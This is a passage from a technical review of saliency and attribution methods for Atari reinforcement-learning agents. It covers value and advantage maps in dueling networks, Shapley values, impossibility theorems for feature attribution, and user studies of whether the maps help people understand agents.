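Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients usually look sensible if they are free to be anything. They proposed that a classifier's logits implicitly describe how likely each image is within its class, so the gradients reflect the structure of the images. They trained networks on small photographs to make this implicit description more or less accurate. Making it more accurate gave cleaner maps, and the gradients of those networks identified pixels unimportant to an ordinary network better than its own gradients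 did. If they are right, a map can trace the objects in a picture without revealing how the network tells the classes apart. The argument relies on softmax and doesn't carry over directly to Q-values, because training ties their level to the return. But it does weaken the inference from a map outlining the road to the network using the road.

### How much of the Enduro pattern follows from the definition

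Wang and colleagues wrote that the advantage map is nearly blank because the choice of action is practically irrelevant with no car in front. The definition partly supports this explanation. If all nine actions are equally good on a given screen and on every slightly different one, each action's Q equals the mean Q across actions on each of these screens. Every centred advantage is then zero on all of them, so its gradient on the given screen is also zero.

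A dark advantage map means that the preference between actions doesn't vary with the pixels. The choice can still matter, as it does in Enduro, where an agent that never accelerates scores nothing. If accelerating beats braking by the same amount on every open-road screen, the centred advantages are large but the map is black. The map can also be bright on a screen where the actions are equal. At x₂ = 0.525 on the two-pixel road, steering and staying have the same Q, but the centred advantage of steering is passing through zero with a slope of 2.

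None of this depends on having two streams, because the Q-values alone determine V and the centred advantages. If an ordinary DQN had the same Q-values as the dueling network, it would have the same maps. Any network with accurate and smooth enough Q-values would produce the contrast between the maps, so the contrast is not evidence that the architecture has separated two kinds of knowledge.

However, the definition doesn't guarantee accuracy or smoothness. The network has to learn to give nearly equal values to the actions on open-road screens and on slightly altered copies of those screens, most of which the game would never draw. Small errors can have steep slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a rapid, shallow wave, ε sin(mx), to a classifier's training loss. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, the wave never changes the loss by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. So a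 network whose advantages were almost right could still produce a bright, noisy map on an empty road.

When a car is ahead, the network must also learn to distinguish near cars from distant ones and learn that the actions now lead to different returns. The definition then requires the centred advantages to respond to something on the screen, but it does not specify which pixels. The network might use the car itself or anything else that reliably accompanies an imminent collision.

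The definition also doesn't determine where the value map should be bright. Anything that raises or lowers all nine Q-values by the same amount, as a distant car plausibly does, appears in the value map but not in the centred advantage map. A near car that lowers most of the Q-values appears in both. So the definition gives no reason to expect the value stream to be insensitive to cars the agent is about to hit.

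### Slopes, effects and choices

Even a centred map has the limits of any gradient, which describes only tiny changes to one screen. Suppose that on the two-pixel road, the advantage of steering rises as before but levels off once the danger is obvious:

A(steer) = 4 · min(0.25, max(0, x₂ − 0.5))

Two rectifiers are enough to build this function. At x₂ = 0.9, the raw advantage is 1 for steering and 0.1 for staying, and the car is the only reason to steer. But the output is flat from x₂ = 0.75 onward, so the advantage map is (0, 0). This effect, called saturation, would make the map fade when the car is closest.

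A related problem is that the value map measures V's sensitivity to each pixel rather than the pixel's contribution to V. On the nearly clear road, as the perturbation map indicated, the distant traffic lowers V more than the near pixel does, although the near pixel has the larger entry in the value map. The distant traffic lowers V by 0.8 and the near pixel lowers it by 0.3, and these amounts, rather than the slopes, explain why V is 8.9 instead of 10.

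Maps of V or Q can also miss what determines the agent's choice of action, because that choice depends on differences between Q-values, which can be tiny. In Wang and colleagues' Seaquest figures, the two best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, less than 0.3% of the average state value. Suppose that covering one patch of the screen lowers all 18 Q-values by 1, and covering another lowers the best by 0.03 and raises the runner-up by 0.03. The first patch dominates any map of V or Q, but only covering the second changes the agent's action, and it does so without changing V.

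The centred advantage handles this example well, since it drops by 0.03 for the second patch and not at all for the first. However, it compares the best action with the average over all actions, not with the second best. If a patch in Enduro lowers the value of one bad action by 9 and leaves the other eight unchanged, the average falls by 1 and the best action's centred advantage rises by 1, although the agent's choice stays the same. One can find the pixels on which a close decision depends by differentiating the gap A(s, best) − A(s, second best). The arbitrary c(s) cancels in the subtraction, so even the raw outputs give the correct gradient.

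The shared image layers also limit how different the two maps can be. If h₁, h₂, … are the 3,136 numbers that both streams receive from those layers, the chain rule gives

∂V/∂s = Σ (∂V/∂hₖ)(∂hₖ/∂s)

∂A/∂s = Σ (∂A/∂hₖ)(∂hₖ/∂s)

The second factor in each product is identical for both streams, so a pixel that affects none of the shared numbers is dark in both maps. All the fine detail in either map comes from the shared layers, where each number summarises a patch of up to 36 by 36 pixels. The streams differ only in how they weight these numbers. Both streams also shape the shared layers during training. Wang and colleagues sent the errors from both streams back into the last convolutional layer and divided the combined signal by √2 to stabilise learning. A car detector in those layers can contribute to both V and A. Differences between the maps therefore show that the streams weight shared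 features differently, not that one part of the network processes the road and another the traffic.

### Shapley values

At night, Enduro shows another car only as a pair of tail lights. Suppose a network's output is 1 if it detects at least one light and 0 otherwise. When both lights are visible, slightly dimming or covering one of them does not change the output. So gradient and perturbation maps can both be blank, even though the output depends entirely on the lights.

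Shapley values solve this case. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Computing them means revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the output, and averaging over all possible orders. Whichever light comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each receives 0.5. Shapley proved that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the whole amount, interchangeable members get equal shares, members who never make a difference get nothing, and each member's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game.

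*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies Shapley values to game-playing agents and separates three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and the prediction of that outcome. A value map explains the prediction, since V is an estimate of return. An advantage map comes closer to explaining behaviour, but advantages are also estimates of return, not the agent's choice of action.

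Their examples show how much these explanations can differ. In one tic-tac-toe position, the agent must block its opponent at once or lose. Both sides play perfectly, so every position the agent reaches ends in a draw and has a value of zero. The nine squares therefore contribute nothing to the prediction. Yet the opponent's two marks contribute most to the outcome, because without seeing them the agent would not know where to block. A perfect value map would be blank here, but that wouldn't mean the marks don't matter.

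Another example is a self-driving car at a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance, and both routes to the destination are equally long. The sign determines which way the car turns but not how far it travels, so Beechey and colleagues credit it for the behaviour and not for the outcome. Similarly, on Enduro's open road, the advantage map is dark because the nine Q-values are nearly equal, but the agent still has to pick the largest. Minute differences between pixels could determine which way it steers.

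Shapley values have their own ambiguity, because someone must specify what the agent would do without certain features. Beechey and colleagues imagine two cars that both turn right when they can read the whole sign. If the direction is hidden, one turns at random, while the other can infer the turn from the distance. For the first car, the direction receives all the credit, 0.5, and the distance none. For the second, each receives 0.25. They usually fill in missing features by averaging over the states the agent visits that match the known features. This avoids impossible screens, but it can give credit to a feature the network never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

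The main obstacle for Atari is the amount of computation. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of the features, and the input of the Enduro network has 28,224 numbers. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. The average squared error fell below 0.01 in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answers. The method also ran stably on versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. They could not check the answers for those versions, and they note that a low training loss doesn't establish accuracy. They have not yet applied the method to anything like raw game screens, though grouping pixels into cars, road and panel would bring the number of features into the range they tested.

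### What theorems rule out

The fairness of Shapley values doesn't guarantee that they predict what a network will do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature receives what it would receive alone. Common forms of Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients on the way from a baseline to the input. The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no test based on such numbers can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to changes near the input.

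An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 0.9. The first function rises from 0 to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5, then stays flat. The second rises from 0 to 2 by the same point, then falls to 1 at 0.9. A complete method gives the pixel a score of 1 in both cases, even though near 0.9 the first function is flat and the second falls with a slope of −2.5.

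The theorem does not apply to the Enduro maps, because plain gradients are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the gradient can always be used to determine whether an output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. Relevance maps fall outside the theorem too, because they add up to Q itself rather than to a difference from a baseline. The Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues prefer fall outside it when features are correlated, because crediting an unused feature breaks linearity. None of this shows that these methods are reliable.

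Bilodeau and colleagues then tested how small a change has to be in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. On some tabular datasets, gradients predicted the response much better than chance. On three image datasets, every method, including gradients, performed close to chance. The image results are a serious reason to avoid interpreting individual pixels. They are a weaker objection to the Enduro interpretation, which concerns whole regions, because errors at single pixels may average out over a car or a stretch of road. But when a car moves into another lane, many pixels change by far more than 10%, well beyond the range where the guarantee holds.

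They propose specifying the question and running the network on many altered inputs. For ten pixels and a network whose output never changes faster than its input, they calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity to 5% changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A narrower question, such as whether the agent still steers left when one car is removed, needs far fewer runs.

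The more recent *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each network, stable across equally good networks, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. The core argument takes four lines and assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. Enduro's tail lights are correlated because they always appear together. One network might rely more on the left light and another on the right, and both could drive equally well. A faithful ranking would put a different light first for each network, so it couldn't be stable. Treating the two lights as a single object avoids the conflict but gives up the order between them. The published Enduro maps come from one trained network, and another that drives just as well could have different bright pixels within the same car.

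## What observers have reported seeing in Enduro

Wang and colleagues published a value map and an advantage map for each of two moments in one network's driving in Enduro. At the first moment, the road ahead is clear. They reported that the value map highlights the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map highlights little, they said, because the choice of action is "practically irrelevant" without traffic. At the second moment, a car is directly in front of the player, and the advantage map becomes bright.

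"The score" must refer to the instrument panel, where the figure closest to a score is the number of cars left to pass. Wang and colleagues did not say which digits the map highlights.

The claim about the advantage stream is stronger in the figure caption than in the results section. According to the results section, the stream "cares more" than the value stream about cars on a collision course. According to the caption, it responds "only when there are cars immediately in front, so as to avoid collisions". A single bright advantage map on an empty road would refute only the caption's claim. The caption also attributes a purpose to the response, avoiding collisions, which a map of sensitivities cannot show.

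The paper's introduction uses the maps to illustrate why two streams should help, with the clear road as an example of a situation where the actions hardly differ. The paper cites the same picture again when it presents the architecture. Its evidence that the design works comes from the corridor experiment and the game scores, not from the maps.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" links to videos, so readers can watch more than two moments. But it does not count how often the advantage map is bright with and without a car ahead, or test whether removing a car changes the network's choice. It also includes no maps of a single-stream network, which would have shown the same contrast if that network's Q-values were the same as the dueling network's.

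The bright horizon has been attributed to new cars appearing there, but the next bend in the road also appears there, which could plausibly explain the brightness too. A network that lowers V before a sharp bend would be sensitive to the horizon even when no car is in sight. Comparing the maps for straight and bending stretches of empty road could separate the two explanations.

### Two more agents that learn Q-values

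Huber and colleagues trained their own dueling agent and published relevance maps for one Enduro frame with several cars ahead. Under the standard z⁺-rule, the map marks the cars and the edge of the road. Under their selective rule, it marks only the nearby cars. On the same frame, they outlined the region that Wang and colleagues' advantage maps had marked in similar situations. They concluded that all three methods identify the area in front of the player's car as the most relevant.

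This gives some support to the 2016 interpretation because it comes from a second trained network and a different kind of map. But Huber and colleagues took the outline from the earlier pictures and did not compute a gradient map for their own agent, so the comparison depends on their judgement of which situations are similar. They also cropped the panel out of the picture, so it cannot show whether the advantage stream uses the number of cars left.

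They preferred the selective map because the course of the road is "not particularly important in this situation", which is a judgement about driving rather than a measurement of the network. A driver about to swerve around a car needs to know how much road is left on either side, and the network may use the road edge for this. The selective rule follows only the largest contributor at each convolutional step, so it can drop the edge from the map even if the edge contributes almost as much as a car.

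*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) added a module to Rainbow that scores regions of the screen by importance. The resulting agent earned more than 2,200 points in Enduro, about as many as Wang and colleagues' network. The module assigns two sets of scores to a 7 by 7 grid of image features. For each set, the researchers took the highest-scoring cell, computed the gradient of its score with respect to the newest frame, and displayed every pixel where the gradient was not zero. They called each displayed region a "gaze".

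In ordinary driving, one gaze covered the player's car and its surroundings, and the other covered cars that the player might hit later, often distant ones. When the agent had only 13 cars left to pass, the second gaze moved from the traffic to the panel. Once the agent had met its quota, the gaze covered the flags instead of the road, and the agent stopped driving. Yang and colleagues called this "slacking" and explained that the agent gets no reward until the next day starts. At dawn, the agent got ready just before the race resumed, which they attributed to its recognising the light grey sky and orange mountains. In fog, the gaze strayed to an empty area beside the road and the agent drove slightly worse.

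The method always produces two gazes, even when nothing on the screen matters, because one cell in each set always has the highest score. Another possible explanation for the flags is therefore that the top score falls on them by default, since training does little to raise the scores of cars while no reward is available. The gaze in fog shows that the top score can fall on a region with no obvious use.

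The agent's behaviour is better evidence here than the saliency maps. The network receives only four frames at a time, so it has no record of having met the quota. Something visible in those frames must cause the agent to stop driving, most likely the flags that replace the number on the panel. The light could also be the cause if the agent usually meets its quota at about the same time of day. The frames are grey, so the network cannot detect that the mountains are orange at dawn, though it could respond to their brightness.

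A gaze is also coarse, because each grid cell draws on a patch of up to 36 by 36 pixels, about 18% of the 84 by 84 picture. A gaze on a distant car therefore includes a lot of road and perhaps the horizon. The module scales the image features before the network splits into its value and advantage streams, so the gazes cannot show whether the two streams use different parts of the screen.

The period after the quota would, however, be a good test of the 2016 interpretation. No reward is available until morning, so a car directly ahead should hardly affect the relative values of the actions until just before then. When the agent is behind such a car, the advantage stream's centred map should stay dark if the stream has learned how much the choice of action matters, but be bright if it responds to any nearby car.

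### Agents with a memory

Greydanus and colleagues reported very different results for their actor-critic agent, which never reached human performance in Enduro. In the frame they published, the actor's blur-based map marks the distant mountains rather than the car the agent should be avoiding. They suggested that the agent uses the mountains "presumably as a navigation anchor" and treated this as a distraction that keeps it from driving well. They omitted the critic's map, so the example doesn't show whether the actor and critic respond to different regions.

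An agent that does not steer by the mountains could produce the same map. Blurring the mountains' outline may shift all the actor's raw scores by the same amount, which the formula counts as saliency even though the agent's choice is unaffected. A distant car is only a few pixels wide, so blurring it changes less of the picture, and the agent's memory of earlier, unblurred frames may still contain the car's position. Even if the mountains do affect the agent's choices, it may drive badly for another reason, such as having learned too little about cars.

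Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built attention into the network. Their agent divides the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Four components, called attention heads, each assign the cells weights that add up to 1. Each head passes on only the weighted sum of the cells' features, which the agent uses for both its actions and its estimate of V. The weights therefore control how much information from each cell gets through, unlike a saliency map, which is computed afterwards.

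A head can select a cell for its content, such as a car, or for its location. Mott and colleagues coloured the weights red where content contributed more and blue where location did. They published ten frames of Enduro with three of the four heads:

- One head scans the horizon for cars and then tracks them, switching from a mixture of content and location to mainly content.
- Another selects mainly by location and stays on the area just ahead of the player. Mott and colleagues called it a "trip-wire" for approaching vehicles.
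- The third mostly follows the player's car and the score.

The agent scored 275% of the human level. Two comparison agents without this form of attention scored 275.0% and 274.5%, so an agent can play Enduro this well without it. The division of work among the heads may reflect this agent's design rather than a requirement of the game.

Mott and colleagues tested whether the bright cells carry the information the agent uses by setting every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero. Scores did not fall in four games, which did not include Enduro. Each cell also contains information from outside the area it covers on the screen, because convolutional layers mix in information from neighbouring areas and a memory layer adds information from earlier frames.

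The name "trip-wire" implies that the agent reacts when a car enters the marked area. Mott and colleagues described such a reaction in Space Invaders, where the agent moves away when a bullet crosses a marked spot beside its ship. For Enduro, they described only where the head's weights lie. Information from a patch of road just ahead of the car could also help the agent stay on the road, and a head used for this would follow the player in the same way. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the agent's steering changes when a car enters the patch.

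George (2023), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, trained a new agent of Mott and colleagues' type with a larger image network for 30 million steps. It scored 504 in Enduro, well below the human score of 860.5. Its attention weights sometimes covered the panel and the player's car, but mostly stayed in the same places as the game changed. George also applied Greydanus and colleagues' blur method to this agent. The actor's map marked approaching cars and the curve of the road, while the critic's map mostly marked the score.

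### Where the observations agree

The table lists what each group reported. Scores in points are comparable with the human score of 860.5.

| Source | Kind of map | Skill in Enduro | Regions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gradients of V and of the best action's advantage | 2,258 points | Value: road, horizon and score. Advantage: little until a car is directly ahead |
| Huber and colleagues | Relevance | Not reported | Cars and road edge, or only nearby cars |
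| Yang and colleagues | Gradients of importance scores | More than 2,200 points | Near and distant cars, panel, flags, sky and mountains |
| Greydanus and colleagues | Blur, actor only | Below human level | Distant mountains, not the car ahead |
| Mott and colleagues | Built-in attention | 275% of human level | Horizon, cars, area ahead of the player, player's car and score |
| George | Blur, actor and critic | 504 points | Actor: cars and curve of the road. Critic: mostly the score |

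Five of the six groups reported that their maps mark cars. This is a weak result, because an agent earns its reward in Enduro by overtaking cars and loses time by hitting them. A score over 2,000 points is enough to show that an agent almost certainly uses the cars in some way. Cars also stand out from the road and move across it, so a map that only highlighted contrast or movement would mark them too.

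Under the more specific 2016 interpretation, the value and advantage outputs respond to different things. Only Wang and colleagues and George described maps of both kinds of output in Enduro. Both reported that the value output is sensitive to the score and the action output to cars, even though their agents had different architectures and the studies used different methods. It also makes sense for the value output to depend on the score panel, since the number of cars left to pass affects future reward.

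Observers disagree about whether the road is associated with value. George found that the actor's map highlighted the road's curve, while the critic's map mostly highlighted the score. Huber and colleagues' standard rule also marked the road edge in a comparison meant to explain the advantage. Results from other agents therefore give some support to the claim that the advantage stream responds to nearby cars, but not to the association of the road with value. An agent has to steer around bends, so there is no reason for the road to matter only to the value stream.

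None of these observations is a test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed claims based on saliency maps and found that the Enduro claims by Wang, Yang and Mott and their colleagues had not been tested by experiment. Beylier and colleagues say that researchers usually inspect a few situations from a single trained agent by eye. Observers who expect cars to matter may also choose frames with cars in them, which makes agreement about cars more likely.

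### Why the observations differ

Some of the differences must come from the method. Huber and colleagues applied two rules to the same agent and frame, and the road edge appeared under only one of them. George's agent had mostly static attention weights, but its blur-based map followed the cars. Someone who saw only the attention weights might have concluded that the agent hardly responds to traffic.

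If an attention head always selects the area ahead of the player, a car entering that area changes the features the head passes on but not its attention weights. The blur method can detect this change because it measures the effect on the output. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but a static attention map is poor evidence that an agent ignores moving objects.

The maps also depend on the agent. Greydanus and colleagues and George used the same blur method on actor-critic agents with a memory, yet one actor's map marked mountains and the other marked cars and the curve of the road. Both agents drove worse than a human, so poor driving alone does not produce a map of mountains. The agents differed in architecture and training, and the frames also differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison why the maps differed. George's static weights also differ from the tracking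 that Mott and colleagues reported for a similar design. George's agent was much weaker and had a different image network, and either may explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues found that one agent's gaze, examined with one method, fell on distant cars, the panel, the flags or an empty roadside, depending on the frame. A frame from the end of the day, published alone, could have suggested that the agent attends to the panel and not the road. Greydanus and colleagues illustrated their observation about the mountains with a single frame, which could mislead in the same way. Counting how often the mountains are bright in the saliency maps over whole races would show whether they are bright throughout or only at certain moments.

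### Actor and critic maps in other games

In other games, Greydanus and colleagues found that the actor and critic generally respond most to very different regions. They inspected three 2,000-frame episodes for each agent that played better than humans. Their clearest example is aiming in Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. The actor's map marks a new target while the critic's map still marks an alien the agent has just destroyed. The agent then shoots at the new target, and the critic's map marks it too. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as the critic anticipating the reward.

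In Space Invaders, the two maps mark the same object at different times, which fits the definitions of the two outputs. Before the shot, the alien's position affects which action is best. Once the bullet has been fired, the agent can no longer steer it, but the expected reward still depends on whether it hits. If the 2016 interpretation is right, the order is reversed in Enduro, where a distant car affects V first and the choice of action later. The separation between value and action therefore does not follow a general rule such as "value is far away and action is nearby". It is also incomplete, because both Space Invaders maps tend to mark the area above the ship.

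Greydanus and colleagues' example from Pong concerns what the agent as a whole responds to. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. After the shot, they highlighted the ball but neither paddle. From watching the play alone, the researchers had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, but they changed their minds after seeing the maps.

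Greydanus and colleagues explained that the ball and the opponent move predictably, so the agent hardly needs to check them. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of actions that works against this particular opponent. But the agent could also be following the ball through its memory. A ball in flight is predictable whoever hit it, so a saliency map that leaves the ball unmarked does not show that the strategy depends on one opponent.

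Another of their experiments fits the memory explanation. When they reduced the numbers in the agent's memory by 1%, the effect on its actions was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They cautioned that the agent might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. In George's Pong agents, which also had a memory, the saliency increased as the ball approached, so the missing ball is not common to all Pong agents with a memory.

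For Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game, Mott and colleagues made blur-based maps for their attention agent and for a comparison agent without attention. They used action probabilities instead of raw action scores, so a shift common to all actions doesn't count as saliency. Both agents' action maps marked the area around the player, but their value maps differed. The comparison agent's value map marked mostly the score displayed on the screen, as George's did in Enduro, while the attention agent's followed possible paths through the maze.

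## Tests with a known answer, and what viewers concluded

Observers could not check the Enduro maps because nobody knew in advance which pixels the networks used. A few experimenters avoided this problem by adding a cue to the screen and training an agent to rely on it. Others found out afterwards what a map should have shown, and some tested whether people who see saliency maps draw correct conclusions about an agent.

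### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame to encode the action that a strong "expert" agent would most probably choose. They then trained new agents to predict that action. These agents could succeed by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

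Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent was scoring at or above human level. The researchers could not tell from watching the agents play which ones could use the hint pixels. But the blur-based maps differed clearly between the two kinds of agent in all three games they tried, and marked the hint pixels for the agents that could use them.

The control agents strengthen this test because hint pixels stand out from their surroundings, and a method that simply marked contrast would highlight them for both kinds of agent. But the experiment did not measure how much each agent relied on the hint. Scrambling the hints during play and recording the drop in score would have measured this. In some frames, the maps of the hint-reading Breakout agent also marked the ball. Without a measure of reliance, it is unclear whether the agent also used the ball or the map was wrong.

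The agents learned to copy actions, so the experiment tests only maps of the action output. It provides no known answer for a value map.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy. The correct answer is the control agent, because the other depends on a hint that the real game doesn't provide.

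| Agent judged more robust | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 students (35.5%) | 18 students (58.1%) |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 students (48.4%) | 8 students (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 students (16.1%) | 5 students (16.1%) |

The number of correct answers rose by seven. The strength of this evidence depends on how many students switched in each direction, which the published percentages do not show. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure is about 9%. With only 31 students, the share who would answer correctly in a larger group could be from about 40% to 75%.

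The study also had no group that watched the videos twice without maps, so some students may have changed their answers because of the second viewing. Their comments suggest that the maps mattered, since they generally explained the switch by saying that the other agent attended to "the green dots". When asked what that agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not identify the control agent as the more robust one.

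### Value and advantage maps in Breakout and Seaquest

Rosynski and colleagues tested the 2016 results on the value and advantage streams in two other games, Breakout and Seaquest. They trained a dueling network on both, and a second dueling agent, with a memory and an attention component, on Seaquest alone. The second agent scored highest, with 9,521 points. They computed maps for each stream by guided backpropagation, and also used plain gradients for the first Seaquest agent.

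In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots fish, collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The table lists the differences described between the value and advantage maps of the same frame.

| Agent | Stronger in the value map | Stronger in the advantage map |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, dueling network | The area where the ball can break through the bricks | The agent's own paddle, slightly |
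| Seaquest, dueling network | The oxygen bar | The agent's own submarine |
| Seaquest, dueling agent with memory | The collected divers and a fish | None described |

A ball that breaks through the last row of bricks bounces between the wall and the ceiling and earns many points, so it makes sense for the value stream to be sensitive to this area. A blur-based map of the critic in Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent gives some support for this. The map was faint until the agent began to tunnel through the bricks, then highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames. However, that agent had a different architecture, and the map was made with a different method.

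The oxygen bar is the clearest example of a difference between the streams. The first Seaquest agent never learned to surface, so an empty bar meant it was about to lose no matter what it did. Low oxygen should therefore reduce all its action values by similar amounts, lowering V without changing its choice of action. The bar's stronger mark in the value map fits this explanation. It also shows that an agent's value output can respond to a danger the agent has not learned to avoid.

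The fish fit the 2016 interpretation less well. If the advantage stream specialises in things the agent must react to now, nearby fish should stand out in its map. The first Seaquest agent's advantage map did mark a fish at the submarine's depth more strongly than fish at other depths. But the better agent's value map marked the fish more strongly than its advantage map did. A fish can be both a source of points and a threat, so there is no reason to expect it in only one map.

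Rosynski and colleagues based their comparisons on single frames and described several of the differences as small. The plain gradients were noisy, and guided backpropagation drops negative signals, so its maps do not show the actual derivatives of V and the advantages. The comparisons were also not a test that the maps could have failed, because no one knew beforehand what the maps should contain. The results are further observations that partly agree with those of Wang and colleagues.

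They also used Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's outputs by their effect on a chosen action, to look for a connection between the maps and the agent's choices. They expected it to emphasise the fish that the agent was swimming towards or away from. The maps marked objects, but showed no visible relationship between those objects and the chosen action.

### A fault that the score did not reveal

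An early version of Rosynski and colleagues' Seaquest agent with a memory scored more than 3,000 points, about as good as a comparable published design, so the score gave no sign of a fault. But when they mapped the two streams separately, the gradients in the value stream were very strong but chaotic, and the network seemed to be learning only through its advantage stream. They traced the problem to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in the step that merges the streams.

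A dueling agent can choose its actions from the advantage stream alone, so it can score well even if its value estimate, V, is wrong. Separate saliency maps of the two streams can reveal the error.

In this case the answer became known only afterwards, when the researchers found the errors in the program. The case is good evidence that stream maps can help with debugging, but it doesn't show how reliable they are. Rosynski and colleagues did not count how often a correctly connected network also produces a chaotic value map. The fault was also severe. A map that shows a stream has failed to learn might still be wrong about which objects a working stream uses.

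They used gradients to find another fault, this time in an actor-critic agent that was not learning. The gradients from its output to its input were zero. Checking each layer, they found that the first three had begun to learn but the memory layers after them had not. Replacing the memory layers with another type fixed the problem. This fault could be found without a picture, because a zero gradient is just as obvious in the printed numbers.

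A faint map does not always indicate a fault. In a working actor-critic agent for Breakout, the actor's gradients were visible only after being multiplied by 250, while the critic's were visible without scaling.

### Saliency maps and explanations of reward

Later studies gave viewers harder tasks than spotting a planted cue. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants predicted the behaviour of a Pac-Man agent from saliency maps that marked whole objects. The participants could match the maps to game situations, but people who saw ordinary screenshots predicted the agent's behaviour just as well.

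*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, another kind of explanation. The 124 participants, all students who had never taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game, and the other three saw it with saliency maps, with reward bars, or with both.

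The reward bars divided each action value into six parts, such as points expected for destroying an enemy fort and points lost by damaging a friendly one. The saliency maps showed how each part responded when objects were changed, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy. These changes are more meaningful than blurring a patch of pixels. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages viewers to read sensitivity as looking.

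At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who saw no reward bars (p = 0.012). The difference between people who saw saliency maps and people who didn't was smaller and not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

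The two explanations seemed to help participants notice different things. Eight participants noticed that the agent wrongly predicted a penalty for harming its allies, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

Participants also predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and its explanation. Neither kind of explanation improved these predictions consistently, and no group got better over the session. At three decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. At another decision point, everyone in the group with only reward bars was wrong, apparently because they did not realise how much the agent's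 own health mattered. Some participants who had both explanations used the saliency maps to work this out.

### Saliency maps added to clips of play

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested saliency maps on video. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal game rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, saw five short clips of each agent. For half of the participants, the researchers picked the clips at random from the agent's play. For the other half, a program picked varied moments in which the best action was worth much more than the second best. Half of each group saw the clips with relevance maps overlaid in green.

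Participants then selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and also judged which of two agents played better.

| Clips | Maps | Average score for selecting objects | Correct comparisons of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

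Choosing better moments helped more than adding maps. The maps made no significant difference to either task, although the improvement from 54% to 65% was close to significant (p = 0.062). Participants who saw important moments with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies than those who saw the same moments without maps (p = 0.088). They more often mentioned that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man.

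For random moments, the average object score was half as high with maps as without. The published test was one-sided, for higher scores with maps, and gave p = 0.965. A one-sided test for lower scores would have given about 0.035. Nobody had predicted this result and the study included many comparisons, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't suggest that the maps helped.

In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its saliency was spread over the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information. According to Huber and colleagues, the saliency was spread out because the agent had not yet learned what mattered. Others found it hard to follow the maps in a moving video. Participants mentioned the green marks in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy.

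The 19 participants who had studied or researched AI seemed to benefit more from the maps when comparing agents. But each condition had only four or five of them, too few to draw a conclusion.

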